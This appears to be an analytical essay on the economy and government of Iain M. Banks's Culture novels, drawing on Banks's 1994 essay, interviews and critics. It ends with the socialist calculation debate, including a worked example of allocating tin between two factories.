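# The economy and government of Iain M. Banks's Culture

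## The Culture, its machines and the books about it

The Culture is a fictional civilisation of about thirty trillion people, many of them machines, spread across the galaxy. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described it in nine novels, a novella and two short stories between 1987 and 2012. By Banks's account, the Culture has no money and no laws. Artificial intelligences called Minds, which are far more capable than any human, run its starships and most of its artificial worlds, including their factories. The Culture is a post-scarcity society, meaning that anyone can have material goods without paying for them or having to work.

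Banks (1954 to 2013) came from Fife and studied English, philosophy and psychology at the University of Stirling. He made his name with *The Wasp Factory* (1984), a novel about a young killer on a remote Scottish island. From 1987 he also published science fiction, using the "M." on those books at his publisher's request. Norman, in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis at Brunel University London, counts thirteen books of science fiction and fifteen of mainstream fiction. Banks died of cancer the year after the last Culture novel came out.

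### The books

In order of publication, the stories are:

- *Consider Phlebas* (1987): during a war between the Culture and the Idirans, an agent on the Idiran side hunts for a stranded Mind.
- "A Gift from the Culture" (1987, short story): an exile from the Culture comes under pressure to commit an act of terrorism with a Culture weapon.
- "Descendant" (1987, short story): a soldier and his intelligent spacesuit try to survive a crash landing.
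- *The Player of Games* (1988): Gurgeh, a bored player of games, travels to the Empire of Azad to compete in the game that decides who rules it.
- *The State of the Art* (1989, novella): a Culture expedition studies Earth in 1977 and considers whether to make itself known.
- *Use of Weapons* (1990): a mercenary named Zakalwe fights the Culture's discreet wars, while alternate chapters go backwards through his past.
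- *Excession* (1996): an object beyond the Culture's understanding appears, and some of the Minds use it to lure a cruel civilisation into war.
- *Inversions* (1998): a doctor and a bodyguard, both apparently from the Culture, serve two rulers on a roughly medieval planet, and nobody ever mentions the Culture by name.
- *Look to Windward* (2000): the Chelgrians, whom a botched Culture intervention plunged into civil war, plan their revenge.
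- *Matter* (2008): a Culture agent who was once a princess goes home after the deaths of her father and brother.
- *Surface Detail* (2010): a murdered woman, alive again thanks to Culture technology, goes after her killer while a war over virtual hells spreads into the real world.
- *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012): a civilisation prepares to Sublime, that is, to leave the material universe for another state of existence, and a secret about its past threatens to come out first.

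Banks also wrote an essay, *A few notes on The Culture*, which Norman dates to 10 August 1994. The essay has a different standing from the fiction because Banks speaks for himself in it. In the stories, the speaker is nearly always someone else, often someone with a grudge or a job to do. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* hates the Culture and is fighting against it. The opening of *The Player of Games*, which The Bookseller printed as an extract, has a narrator who declines to give a name: "Me? I'll tell you about me later." The final chapter reveals that the narrator is a machine working for the Culture's own covert branch, and that it has been manipulating Gurgeh under a second identity. Norman points out that this makes much of the preceding story hard to verify, including what readers have learnt about the covert branch itself.

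The essay is not neutral either. In a 2010 email interview, which Roberts (2014) published as *A Few Questions About the Culture*, Banks said that he had tried hard to put the case against the Culture in *Consider Phlebas*. Asked how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view, he answered "Probably too much", and summed up with "La Culture: c'est moi." The essay is therefore the best evidence of what Banks meant, but rather poor evidence that such a society would work. He also wrote it midway through the series, before *Excession* and the later books, and its general statements need not hold everywhere in the novels. Roberts pointed out that, although the essay says people in the Culture can switch pain off, a character in *Consider Phlebas* falls while climbing and lies in pain for a day. Banks replied that not everyone has the full set of alterations or uses the ones they have,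 and that the system is not perfect in every individual.

### Who lives there, and where

The biological citizens descend from seven or eight humanoid species whose space-living members formed a loose federation about nine thousand years before the stories. Nearly all of them are genetically altered. They live for 350 to 400 years, can change sex over the course of a year, and can release drugs into their blood at will from specialized glands. Drones are conscious, self-propelled machines of roughly human intelligence, and they are citizens with equal standing.

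A Mind is another order of being. Every Culture starship above the interplanetary class has one. Banks compares the Mind to a brain and the ship to its body, in that the Mind is the part that matters and the rest is life support and transport. The ships don't need a human crew, and Banks writes that the humans and drones aboard have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The phrase is a joke, but he makes it in the one text where he writes as himself rather than through a character.

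Hardly anyone in the Culture lives on a planet. Many more people live permanently on ships, and more again in Rocks, which are hollowed-out asteroids, most of them with engines attached. The majority live on Orbitals. An Orbital is a ring about three million kilometres across that orbits a star, with land, sea and air on its inner surface. Its spin produces apparent gravity and a cycle of day and night. The Hub, a station at the centre that is not attached to the rim, houses the Orbital's controlling intelligence. This intelligence is often a Mind, and people call it "Hub" too. It runs, or helps to run, transport, manufacturing and maintenance, and serves as telephone exchange, library and traffic control.

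Banks's figures for Orbitals largely explain why land is not a source of conflict. He estimates that the matter in one planet like the Earth would make 1,500 full Orbitals, each with twenty times the Earth's surface and eventually room for perhaps 50 billion people. Together they would house 75 trillion people, more than twice the population of the Culture. He adds that nobody would take a planet apart, which would be delinquent, since the comets and loose debris of an ordinary solar system nearly always provide enough matter for at least one Orbital. Builders usually begin with a pair of Plates, slabs of land and water at least a thousand kilometres to a side, and add more pairs as the population grows.

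Norman traces the Culture's plenty to a different source, the Energy Grid, a layer of energy between universes. He thinks the Culture draws limitless power from it and can convert that power into limitless matter. But Banks, who invented the Grid and calls it fake in the essay, uses it there only to drive starships. He also says that the Culture prefers collecting matter to creating it from nothing, and that even its largest ships need raw material. The plenty he has in mind seems to come mostly from using very good engineering to build things out of rubble. He concedes that this engineering may be impossible, since no known material could hold the Culture's huge spinning rings together.

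Contact and Special Circumstances take up a much larger share of the novels than of the Culture itself. Contact finds, studies and deals with other civilisations. It flies the General Systems Vehicles, which are kilometres long and have millions aboard. Each ship carries all the Culture's knowledge and can do anything that anyone can do elsewhere in the Culture. Special Circumstances is the part of Contact that handles covert and violent work, sometimes through hired outsiders such as Zakalwe. Banks warns that Contact is no more typical of the Culture than an army is of a peaceful country, and most citizens rarely meet one of its ships. The novels' focus on Contact limits what readers can learn from them about the economy. Norman observes that *The Player of Games* is the only book in the series that spends much time with a citizen at home.

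### An ordinary day

That citizen, Gurgeh, lives near a fjord on an Orbital called Chiark. His life there and Banks's essay provide enough detail to describe a citizen's day, with one or two gaps.

Banks does not explain in the essay how anyone orders a meal, but the technology he describes suggests an answer. A citizen carries a terminal, a small device in whatever shape the owner likes, which gives instant access to other people, the Culture's stores of information and the Hub. The factories lie out of sight beneath the landscape, many of them in the hollow undersides of the mountains, and shafts connect them to the surface. Simple service machines, which are not conscious, do the menial work. Someone who wants a meal or a coat therefore probably asks aloud, and an unconscious machine makes or fetches it with little or no conscious attention from the Hub.

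People request houses in the same way as smaller things. The most common household is several generations of relatives sharing a dwelling or a cluster of dwellings, but some people live alone and far from anyone. Even an isolated house has its own shaft down to the transport system. Banks describes no waiting list for houses and no office that allots them. Orbitals have so much space that one person's house need not deprive anyone else of room, though it could still spoil a neighbour's view.

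Citizens travel around an Orbital in cars that run through vacuum along its outer surface, where no air slows them. They reach the cars by going down a shaft, and in a town the nearest one is a few minutes' walk away. People travel over the land when they want to enjoy the trip. Cruise ships carry them between the stars, and at most times during the period of the stories, up to a tenth of the population, or three trillion people, may be travelling in space. They could see the same sights at home in virtual reality, but Banks explains that this kind of tourism is in fashion.

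The novel also shows how Gurgeh spends his time. It opens with him and his friend Yay in armoured suits in a desert, shooting at small flying missiles that shoot back. When he loses, his suit paralyses him and a small voice tells him he is dead. Soon afterwards he is back on his feet, complaining that the game is for children. He also lectures at a university as a guest, without a salary.

Nobody in the Culture gets a salary, because there is nothing to spend it on. Norman quotes an interview in which Banks compared a chequebook to a ration book, since money is a way of sharing out scarce goods and a society with enough of everything has no need to ration. Banks told Roberts that in a society without money there is neither the need nor the means to be a true professional in any field. People write music because they enjoy it, and they know almost any Mind could do it better.

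Things still matter to their owners, though. Gurgeh keeps a rusting iron cannon that a former lover made for him. By his account, she took up forging as a pastime and made pokers and fire grates before moving on to cannon. A machine could copy the cannon exactly, yet when he prepares to leave home he photographs the one she made. It illustrates Banks's claim in the essay that where material scarcity is unknown "the only real value is sentimental value". A copy would cost nothing, but it would be worth almost nothing to Gurgeh because she hadn't made it.

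### Who does the work

Banks argues that the Culture can provide for its people without making servants of its conscious machines. He maintains that any job can be automated in such a way that a machine "well below the level of potential consciousness" can do it. A computer running a factory might seem staggeringly clever to us, but the Culture's own intelligences would regard it as a glorified calculator. He writes that it is no more exploited than an insect that pollinates a tree whose fruit a human later eats.

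Some manufacturing and maintenance still needs intelligent supervision. Banks expects humans and machines to volunteer for it because the task is interesting and takes little effort. The Culture can also adjust how much supervision the work requires to match how much people want to do, because Banks believes people hate to feel useless as well as exploited.

In Banks's *Use of Weapons*, a visitor watches people building a starship and asks whether machines couldn't do it faster. A builder laughs and says of course they could. She does it because it's fun, and because when the ship finally leaves with three hundred people on board she will be able to think that she helped. Birds fly better than humans, she tells him, but humans still go gliding. The scene supports the claim that some people would build ships unpaid. But the builder is an enthusiast who chose the job and could drop it tomorrow,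 so her pleasure is no evidence about dull or filthy work. For that work, the Culture depends on its rule about unconscious machines, which Banks lays down without arguing for it. A novelist may do that, but someone who wanted to borrow the idea would have to show that no necessary job needs a mind that could dislike doing it.

The rule does not cover the Minds either. A Hub is fully conscious and on duty all day. Banks defends this by saying that the Culture's intelligences find their existence rewarding, partly because their makers design them to, which is a different argument from saying that there is nobody to exploit.

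### A man who wanted cable cars

Norman retells an episode from *Look to Windward* in which a citizen's request is, unlike most, large enough to reveal something about how the Culture runs. A citizen of the Orbital Masaq' asks the Hub to build a cable-car system across a stretch of wilderness. The Hub declines because the area was designed as a wilderness, but it tells him he may build the system himself and gives him the manufacturing capacity and design time. He finds volunteers, and the pylons start going up. Other citizens, calling themselves the Preservationeers, then start undoing the work, and the Hub has to arbitrate. A long series of votes follows, including votes on who should have a vote, and the electorate grows from the neighbourhood to the whole Orbital. The man eventually finishes his line and promises not to build another one elsewhere.

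The quarrel is about the land. In Norman's account, nobody complains about the factory time or asks what else could have been made with it, and there is no price from which they could work that out. The Hub may have so much capacity that the question never comes up, or it may settle the question privately before anyone thinks to ask. This raises the question of how an economy without prices decides what to make and for whom.

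The cable cars also raise the question of who rules a society in which everyone may vote and the Minds run the factories. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Banks, Iain M*, the Culture contains no hierarchy that keeps itself in power by controlling limited resources. The cable cars partly support this, since the Hub disliked the scheme and supplied it anyway. But the man had to ask, the Hub decided whether to provide the capacity, and it is hard to see where else on Masaq' he could have gone for his pylons if it had refused.

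## Banks's socialism and the space opera he wrote against

Banks invented the Culture to give a mercenary an employer. He told Roberts in 2010 that when he was getting ready to write *Use of Weapons* in the 1970s, he wanted its hero, Zakalwe, a supremely able warrior, to be fighting for the good guys. Good societies don't usually hire such people, so Banks created one that was "basically on the side of the angels" but would use Zakalwe for dirty work it could justify. From the start, he said, the Culture had to prove statistically, and not just assert, that its interference in other societies generally did good. He expected to use the idea once, but his other ideas began to gather round it.

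Banks had told much the same story in a 1989 interview, quoted by Norman, in which he said he wanted Zakalwe to work for "the unarguably good guys" so that the emphasis would fall on Zakalwe's morality and not on theirs. This may be why he gave the Culture an economy, even though it began as a device for a war story. A socialist like Banks could hardly see a society with rich and poor people as unarguably good.

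His other motive was dissatisfaction with the science fiction he was reading. He found British science fiction "a bit miserablist" and American science fiction "too right wing". He wanted to combine the thoughtfulness and sense of proportion of British science fiction with the energy and optimism of American. Ken MacLeod, a school friend who also became a science fiction writer and read the Culture novels in draft, described the choice between the two in nearly the same terms, though he admitted he was generalising unfairly.

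Norman also quotes the critic Nick Hubble, who traces the whole idea of the Culture to Banks seeing men use pocket calculators to check whether their firm was cheating them. Banks thought he saw this on the building site of Inverkip power station, where he spent a few months in the 1970s as a clerk handling the workers' pay and bonuses. When Roberts put to him MacLeod's milder version, that the sight had made him feel technology was empowering, Banks agreed only "up to a point".

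### What kind of socialist

Banks told Roberts that the politics of the Culture novels was "more kind of generally socialist or communitarian" than specifically Scottish. According to Norman, Banks had long voted Labour but lost patience with the party under Tony Blair. MacLeod recalled that Banks then gave his practical vote to the Scottish National Party and his protest vote to the Scottish Socialists, out of reformism and hatred of the Conservatives rather than nationalism. Schiller, in *The Culture War*, an essay on Banks's billionaire fans, describes him as a member of the Scottish Socialist Party. By MacLeod's account, Banks opposed every war Britain fought in his lifetime except Kosovo. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, he cut up his passport and posted it to Blair.

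His clearest statement of principle to Roberts separates socialism from abundance. A "practical utopia", he said, is any society that people run for the benefit of everyone rather than a few, with whatever technology they have, so even hunter-gatherers could achieve one. The Culture is an "idealistic" utopia, which has no scarcity and can do more or less as it likes. On this view, factories and starships make the Culture comfortable, but its politics depends on whom it is run for. Banks doubted that human beings could achieve even the practical kind. He thought we were too xenophobic and too quick to turn to violence, and would probably have to alter our genes first, although he said he would love to be wrong.

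### Empires, infantry and paying for air

Space opera is adventure fiction on an interstellar scale, with starships, aliens, battles and usually an empire. The American writer Wilson Tucker coined the name in 1941 as an insult, modelling it on "soap opera" and "horse opera", a term for westerns. Norman quotes Ursula Le Guin's 1975 complaint that American science fiction writers treated wealth as a virtue, military virtues as ethical ones and capitalism as the destiny of the galaxy, and never raised socialism as an alternative.

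Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, one of the works Norman cites, is a good example of the imperial strand. A mathematician, Hari Seldon, foresees the fall of the empire that rules the galaxy. He uses a statistical science of large populations to shorten the dark age that will follow and bring about a second empire. The colony he founds extends its power over its neighbours, partly through traders. The novel assumes that a peaceful galaxy needs an empire. E. E. Smith's *Lensman* novels, which Norman puts beside it, assume that a police force can safely hold enormous power if its officers are good enough men. The Culture keeps part of this tradition. Special Circumstances also steers whole societies by statistics, and Banks asks readers to trust the character of those in charge.

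Robert Heinlein was the more direct target. In *Starship Troopers* (1959), only people who have completed a term of voluntary state service may vote, and the hero serves his as an infantryman. A teacher tells his class that force has settled more questions in history than anything else. Norman cites David Haddock, who edits a fanzine about Banks, as saying that Banks wrote his first Culture novel as "a radical version of Starship Troopers". In the Culture, by contrast, fighting confers no political rights, and the society has so few warriors that it recruits them from outside.

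Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), which Schiller lists among novels of right-wing libertarianism, is closer to the Culture. Its lunar colonists rebel against an authority on Earth that controls their grain trade. They have few laws and settle most disputes by custom and private agreement. A conscious computer runs much of the colony's machinery and helps the rebels win. A reader could find the same friendly machine and dislike of government in Banks. But Heinlein's colonists pay for everything, including air. They think freedom means making their own bargains and defending what they have, by force if necessary. On an Orbital, air, food and housing are free, so nobody has to bargain to live.

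Even the more progressive space operas kept ranks and uniforms. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Political History of the Future* (2018) takes up a comparison from Paul Kincaid's study of Banks. The crews of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* say they are peaceful explorers, but they serve in an organisation with a military chain of command. In *The State of the Art*, by contrast, when a man aboard a Culture ship declares himself its captain, the Mind that runs the ship humours him and the other passengers roll their eyes.

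But Banks's picture of American science fiction as right-wing was too simple. Le Guin, an American, published *The Dispossessed*, a novel about an anarchist society on a barren moon, in 1974. Samuel Delany, another American, followed in 1976 with *Triton*, where people can remake their bodies and there is no formal system of law. Norman thinks that Le Guin's books clearly inspired the Culture. Banks told Roberts that she might have influenced him but that he didn't know.

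Not everyone noticed that Banks was writing against space opera. In 1987 the critic John Clute thought *Consider Phlebas* started as orthodox space opera and ended by subverting it, but Colin Greenland, also an experienced reader of science fiction, wrote in another review that it "conforms throughout". Banks called the Culture stories "me at my most didactic", but added that the funny names and the action largely hid the lesson. In *Consider Phlebas*, the first Culture novel, readers also have to work out that his sympathies differ from the hero's.

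### Thatcher

The Culture can be read as a reply to Margaret Thatcher, who was prime minister from 1979 to 1990. The first six Culture stories, from *Consider Phlebas* to *Use of Weapons*, all came out while she was in office. Her governments sold state industries, weakened the trade unions and cut income tax for the highest earners, and a society with no money and no employers looks like a pointed answer to those policies. Norman argues more generally that Banks imagined a civilisation beyond scarcity and class in order to criticise the inequalities of his own time.

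Banks's language encourages it too. He told Roberts in 2010 that Thatcher had done everything in her power "to turn selfishness from a vice into a virtue", and called Britain a "Greedist" culture in the grip of "Marketolatry", the worship of markets. He used the two words again to explain the Culture, which he said deeply distrusted both. Banks even used selfishness to explain why the Culture stays in the material universe when it could Sublime. He called Subliming "ultimately" a selfish act, and said the Culture had put it off, at least for a while, to make the physical universe a better place.

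The chronology counts against reading the Culture as a response to Thatcher. Norman reports that Banks started the first draft of *Use of Weapons* in 1974, before Thatcher led her party or the country. When Roberts asked him how much the election of 1979 had affected his thinking about utopia, Banks replied, "Almost no impact, at least immediately". He said he had been thinking about a civilisation that rose from a dozen others, each made up of hundreds of states too small to matter statistically. Banks despised Thatcher and had good reason to present the Culture as an attack on her, so I see no motive for him to play down the connection.

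The attack on Thatcher also came in an answer about a different book, *Transition* (2009), soon after the financial crash, and that answer was aimed mainly at the bankers who had kept their bonuses. It is good evidence of what Banks thought in 2010 but weaker evidence of his aims in the 1970s. Thatcher cannot have prompted him to invent the Culture, but she may well have made the books more pointed. Banks reworked *Use of Weapons* with MacLeod's help before it appeared in 1990, and only a comparison with the early draft could show what the Thatcher years added.

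The critic at Lawyers, Guns & Money considers the Cold War a better background, when Western countries advertised themselves as free and prosperous and worried about what they owed to people who were neither. The Culture's enemies call it soft and pleasure-loving, as the West's enemies called the West. This reading fits the dates better, since it covers the 1970s as well as the 1980s. It also helps to explain how a society that Banks thought of as socialist could look familiar to readers who were not socialists.

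### The libertarian claim

Some of those readers were libertarians. American libertarians generally want the state to do little more than protect people and their property, and to leave the rest to markets and voluntary agreement. When Roberts told Banks that many critics saw the Culture as a libertarian ideal, Banks said he had had no idea, and that he "pretty much" despised American libertarianism. He asked which bit of having no private property and no money these people had missed. He called the Culture "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". But he allowed that libertarianism could be a progressive force in the right circumstances, and he expected to agree with it in some areas.

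Banks was answering earlier critics, since the fullest statement of the libertarian case appeared three years later, after his death. *The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks* (2013), published in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, concedes that Banks hated libertarianism and quotes a character in *Transition* who calls it "a simple-minded right wing ideology". It nevertheless presents the Culture as a "left-libertarian thought experiment". In place of a government, people form groups to solve problems as they arise, and anyone may do almost anything to which the others involved consent. In *Surface Detail*, for example, a man lets a Mind occupy his body for a year with no other conditions, and the Mind abuses it for its own amusement. Some other Minds think the bargain is in poor taste but accept it because the man agreed. The article adds that many of Banks's villains are rulers who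 have seized control of a society's wealth and people, and that the Culture's own attempts to reform other societies often go wrong.

Reason's account of personal freedom in the Culture is persuasive, and it acknowledges that the Culture has no money, but it does not deal adequately with property. Most American libertarians think people stay free of one another's power by owning and trading things, whereas Banks thought people were free when they did not need anything from an owner. He told Roberts that people in the Culture command its technology largely because the Culture is not capitalist, so nobody works for fear of starving. Consent means more there, because someone who can refuse any offer and still eat has not agreed out of need. Reason admires this consent but does not explain how it would survive if somebody owned the Orbital.

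Schiller suggests that such different readers can all claim the Culture because Banks hardly ever shows how it came about. A socialist can imagine that Marxism produced it, and a libertarian that free markets did. The few hints in Banks's 1994 essay don't favour the libertarian, since the Culture's founding ships and habitats joined forces to stay independent of companies ("autonomous commercial concerns") as well as nation states.

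### Technology owners

The Culture's best-known admirers now own or run technology companies. Constance Grady of Vox, in an essay that QOSHE carried as *The tech billionaires are missing the point of their favorite sci-fi series* (2025), lists Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among them. Bezos has twice tried to adapt the books for television at Amazon, and Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club. Musk named SpaceX's drone ships after Culture starships and in 2018 called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". In November 2025, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk says AI and robotics will make money 'irrelevant'*, he predicted that AI would remove the need for money and recommended Banks's novels as a guide to a good outcome. This partly matches the view of Banks, who regarded money as a form of rationing. But Banks also objected to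 private property, and a few companies could own all the robots even if goods cost nothing. Musk's prediction could therefore come true without producing the society Banks wanted, one that people run for everyone's benefit.

Most critics think these admirers misread Banks. The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025) imagined that he would be horrified, and Walter (2026), in *Why Elon Musk can never understand Iain M. Banks*, blamed Musk's class as well as his money. The Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here*, from a British free-market think tank, sided with Musk and Bezos against one such critic. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, also think these readers get Banks wrong, but argue that the novels themselves are part of the attraction. Musk has recommended *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* alongside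 *Excession*, and other admirers include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has cited *The Player of Games* in an essay. Boucher and McAvan argue that Special Circumstances, which does harm now for the sake of a better future, offers such people a flattering model for the disruption their products may cause. This is hard to establish, because Musk, Bezos and Hassabis have publicly praised mostly the Culture's pleasant future and its machines. Boucher and McAvan's stronger argument is that the novels make it seem normal for superintelligent machines to govern on everyone's behalf. A reader who already wants that can find it in Banks without misreading him.

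## The 1994 essay's argument for planning over markets

*A few notes on The Culture* gives Banks's own view of how an economy should decide what to make. Ken MacLeod posted the essay on 10 August 1994 to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups older than the web. He explained that Banks had asked him to, and that the text answered many frequently asked questions and no doubt raised more. A notice at the end required permission for commercial use but encouraged any other use, including "tearing to shreds", so long as people acknowledged the source. Neither of the two replies in the thread mentions economics. One reader asked how literature students came to know so much science, and another reformatted the essay for printing and offered copies by email.

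Banks's friend MacLeod, who posted the essay, signed the post with a joke about being "completely surrounded by the state", which he credited to D. R. Steele. This is presumably David Ramsay Steele, whose book *From Marx to Mises* (1992) defends the best-known economic argument against planning. MacLeod therefore probably knew that argument, though Banks does not mention it in the essay.

The passage on economics is only a few paragraphs long. Banks calls his view "profoundly unfashionable", as it was in August 1994. The Soviet Union had broken up less than three years earlier. The Labour Party had elected Tony Blair as its leader three weeks before the essay was posted, and within a year he persuaded the party to drop the commitment to common ownership from its constitution.

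### From blind evolution to deliberate plans

Banks believes that an economy run to a plan can be both more productive than a market economy and morally better. He means real economies, although the essay is about an imaginary one. He writes "can be" because he does not think that any planned economy so far has shown what planning could do.

Banks starts with the market, which he calls "a good example of evolution in action". People try everything and see what works. Most new products fail and a few spread, and nobody has to know in advance which will spread. He doesn't deny that this gets results. He even allows that it might be a perfectly satisfactory way to manage resources morally, provided nobody ever treated a sentient creature purely as a resource.

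Under Banks's proviso, a market is morally acceptable if nobody is treated as a mere resource. Nobody in the Culture is, so it could run a market without wronging anyone, though Banks does not draw this conclusion. His moral argument against markets therefore applies to Earth rather than to the Culture.

On Earth, Banks argues, the market is "a crude and essentially blind system" that cannot distinguish unused matter from suffering people. If nobody will pay for a heap of scrap metal or a welder's labour, the metal stays in the yard and the welder is out of work. In terms of prices the two cases are alike, since each is a supply without a buyer. The Bengal famine of 1943 is an example of the suffering that can result. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal had only slightly less food that year than in the years before. But the price of rice had risen far beyond what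 rural labourers earned, and they starved without any trader having to wish them harm.

The obvious reply is that governments can correct for this with taxes, benefits and public stocks of food. Banks answers in half a sentence that corrections drastic enough to work would be liable to cripple the efficiency that is the market's main attraction. He gives no evidence, and the history of western Europe since 1945 mostly contradicts him. Denmark, for example, spends a very large share of its national income on welfare and is still one of the richest countries in the world. He is right that the compassion there comes from voters and officials rather than the market, but an economist could agree and still not want a planned economy.

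Banks's harshest criticism is of people who worship the market. He considers the market itself "perversely innocent" because it is mechanical. He calls the human decision to rank it above every other moral and political value "a kind of synthetic evil", and attributes that decision to selfishness rather than hatred. He was still making the same complaint in 2010, when he talked to Roberts about "Marketolatry".

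Banks's alternative is intelligence, which can look "farther ahead than the next aggressive mutation", set long-term aims and work towards them. He writes that "the market merely shines (and the feudal gutters), the planned lases". A lamp throws light in all directions, while the waves in a laser travel in step along a single beam. He assumes that markets and planning produce the same amount of raw invention, and that planning only directs it. That is a lot to assume, since defenders of markets usually think that markets produce more invention. In a market, they argue, anyone with a little money can try an idea that everyone else thinks is stupid.

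Banks adds that planning needs the "continual, intimate and decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry". Citizens have to choose the goals and help design and carry out the plans. He says this participation was always missing from the planned economies of our own world, so he blames their failure on a lack of democracy. On this view, a more democratic Soviet Union might have planned well, but the economists he was ignoring would expect it to have run into much the same trouble.

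Banks also leaves room for "serendipity and chance". He thinks one of the most important settings to get right in a democratically designed economy is how far they affect its higher functions, but he does not suggest what that setting should be.

Banks ends the argument by predicting that we shall one day give up the market for the "precision creation" of a planned economy. He draws an analogy with evolution: our libraries now hold more information than our genes do, and we may soon build conscious machines, repeating in about a century what took evolution billions of years. The analogy doesn't prove much. An admirer of markets could even cite it in favour of unplanned processes, because evolution produced human intelligence without a plan.

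Banks then says that the Culture "has gone beyond even" a planned economy. Its economy is so much a part of its society that it is "hardly worthy of a separate definition", and its only limits are imagination, philosophy, manners and a taste for wasting as little as possible. He thinks of planning as something a society like ours might do on the way to being like the Culture, so the Culture is not his example of a planned economy, although readers often treat it as one. Norman quotes the critic Farah Mendlesohn, who also denies that the Culture is a planned society and calls it "a neo-anarchist collection of individuals".

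### Blind or just slow?

In the essay, Banks treats intelligence as the opposite of the market. He compares the market to evolution, a slow natural process without foresight, and the planned economy to an intelligent machine. Readers could easily take this to mean that the market is a crude artificial intelligence, but Banks does not say so. He also likens feudal, market and planned economies to a guttering candle, a lamp and a laser. Since all three give light, the metaphor suggests that the economies do one job with increasing precision, but he does not call markets a primitive form of planning.

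Banks doesn't supply the missing statement in his interviews either. In 2010 he told Roberts what he thought of people who worship markets, but not what a market is. In February 2008 he said in *In conversation with Patrick Ward* that "Highly advanced capitalism will produce the Culture whether it likes it or not". This makes markets a route by which a society may reach plenty, but it doesn't make them a form of planning. Banks was also less certain than in the 1994 essay, where he was sure that planning would replace the market. He told Ward that aiming for the Culture through socialism or communism might make it easier to achieve, "or not", and that finding out would take some simulating. He added that there might be a case for a "thin capitalism" less cruel than the kinds we have had.

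The Polish economist Oskar Lange came much nearer to the popular summary in his essay *The Computer and the Market* (1967), published two years after his death. In the 1930s, Lange had defended socialism against economists who said that planners could never work out the right prices. He argued that a planning board could find them by trial and error, as a market does. It would raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up, while people went on choosing what to buy. By the 1960s, he thought the board could simply put the equations into an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He wrote that the market might be considered "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

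Lange and Banks both expected something better to replace the market, but they found different faults in it. Lange thought it was slow, because it finds roughly the right answer by trial and error, and a fast computer could reach the same answer sooner. Banks thought it was blind to people like the unemployed welder, and a computer that solved the market's equations in a second would have the same fault. So Banks needed citizens to decide the goals, while Lange could leave a good deal to the machine. Even Lange wanted to keep some of the market. He saw the computer's real advantage in long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide to what people will need in twenty years.

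### Tin

Lange was answering the calculation problem, which the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises set out in 1920, when several European governments were seriously considering socialism. If the public owns every factory, mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no prices. Mises asked how such a society would decide whether to build a new railway, which would save transport costs but use up steel, coal and labour that could make other things. He argued that the planners would know how much steel they had, but without prices they would have no common unit in which to add up the costs and compare them with the savings.

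Friedrich Hayek, who came from the same school of economics, moved the argument from arithmetic to knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he imagined that tin had become scarcer somewhere in the world, because a mine had failed or someone had found a new use for it. The price goes up, and people who use tin start to economise. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those too, and the effects spread through the whole economy. Hardly anyone involved needs to know why tin became scarce. Each of them knows something that no planner does, such as which of their customers would accept a thinner coating.

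In this example, which uses invented numbers, a cannery and a solder factory both need tin. The table shows how much each additional tonne is worth to each factory, in thousands of pounds.

| | 1st tonne | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannery | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Solder factory | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

With ten tonnes of tin available, the best plan is to give the cannery and the solder factory five each, for a total value of 90. If a mine fails and only seven tonnes are left, the best plan is three for the cannery and four for the solder factory, for a total of 71. A market produces this allocation if the price settles at about 7.5, because the cannery then buys only the three tonnes it values above that price and the solder factory buys four. A planner who has the table can reach the same result by giving out the tin one tonne at a time, always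 to whichever of the two values the next tonne more.

With two users and one metal, anyone can do this by hand, but a real economy has millions of products, each of them used to make others. Computers can overcome this part of the objection, and to a large extent already have. Spyros Samothrakis's *Artificial Intelligence inspired methods for the allocation of common goods and services* (2021) proposed an automated planning system that works at the level of individual factories and citizens. In his experiments, ordinary hardware could plan for up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, a task he called "trivial". A real economy is larger, but it seems very unlikely that size alone would prevent a Mind, or even a good data centre, from planning one.

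The problem is that the planner has to get the figures in the table from the cannery and the solder factory, and the cannery does better if it exaggerates. Suppose it adds five to every figure. Even if the planner's computer works perfectly, it will now give the cannery five of the seven tonnes and leave the solder factory with two, and the true total will drop from 71 to 66. In a market, bidding according to the exaggerated figures would cost the cannery money. To get the fifth tonne, it would have to outbid the solder factory, which would pay up to 10 for a tonne that is worth 6 to the cannery.

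Honest managers would only partly solve this. The manager of the cannery may not know what the fifth tonne is worth to her until tin becomes expensive and she has a reason to try a thinner coating. No amount of computing power would let a planner collect this knowledge beforehand, because it doesn't exist until people have to give something up.

In *Simple Rules for a Complex World with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde makes the same distinction. He concedes that machine learning might soon solve the problem if it were only the difficulty of the calculation or the speed of gathering data. But he argues that the information is dispersed, and that without a market people have no incentive to reveal it or to create more by trying new things. He concludes that "digital socialism" is as much of a chimera as the old kind.

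His case is strong against a planner who abolishes choice, but weaker if people can still choose. Lange's board let people spend their incomes as they liked and tracked which goods ran out. A modern version could give everyone the same number of points each month to spend freely, and use software to adjust production to match. This would supply much of the missing knowledge, at least about consumer goods. However, points that people earn, save and spend are very close to money, and the scheme would effectively keep prices. A socialist who mainly objects to rich people could accept that, but Banks also objected to money.

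### Replies on Banks's behalf

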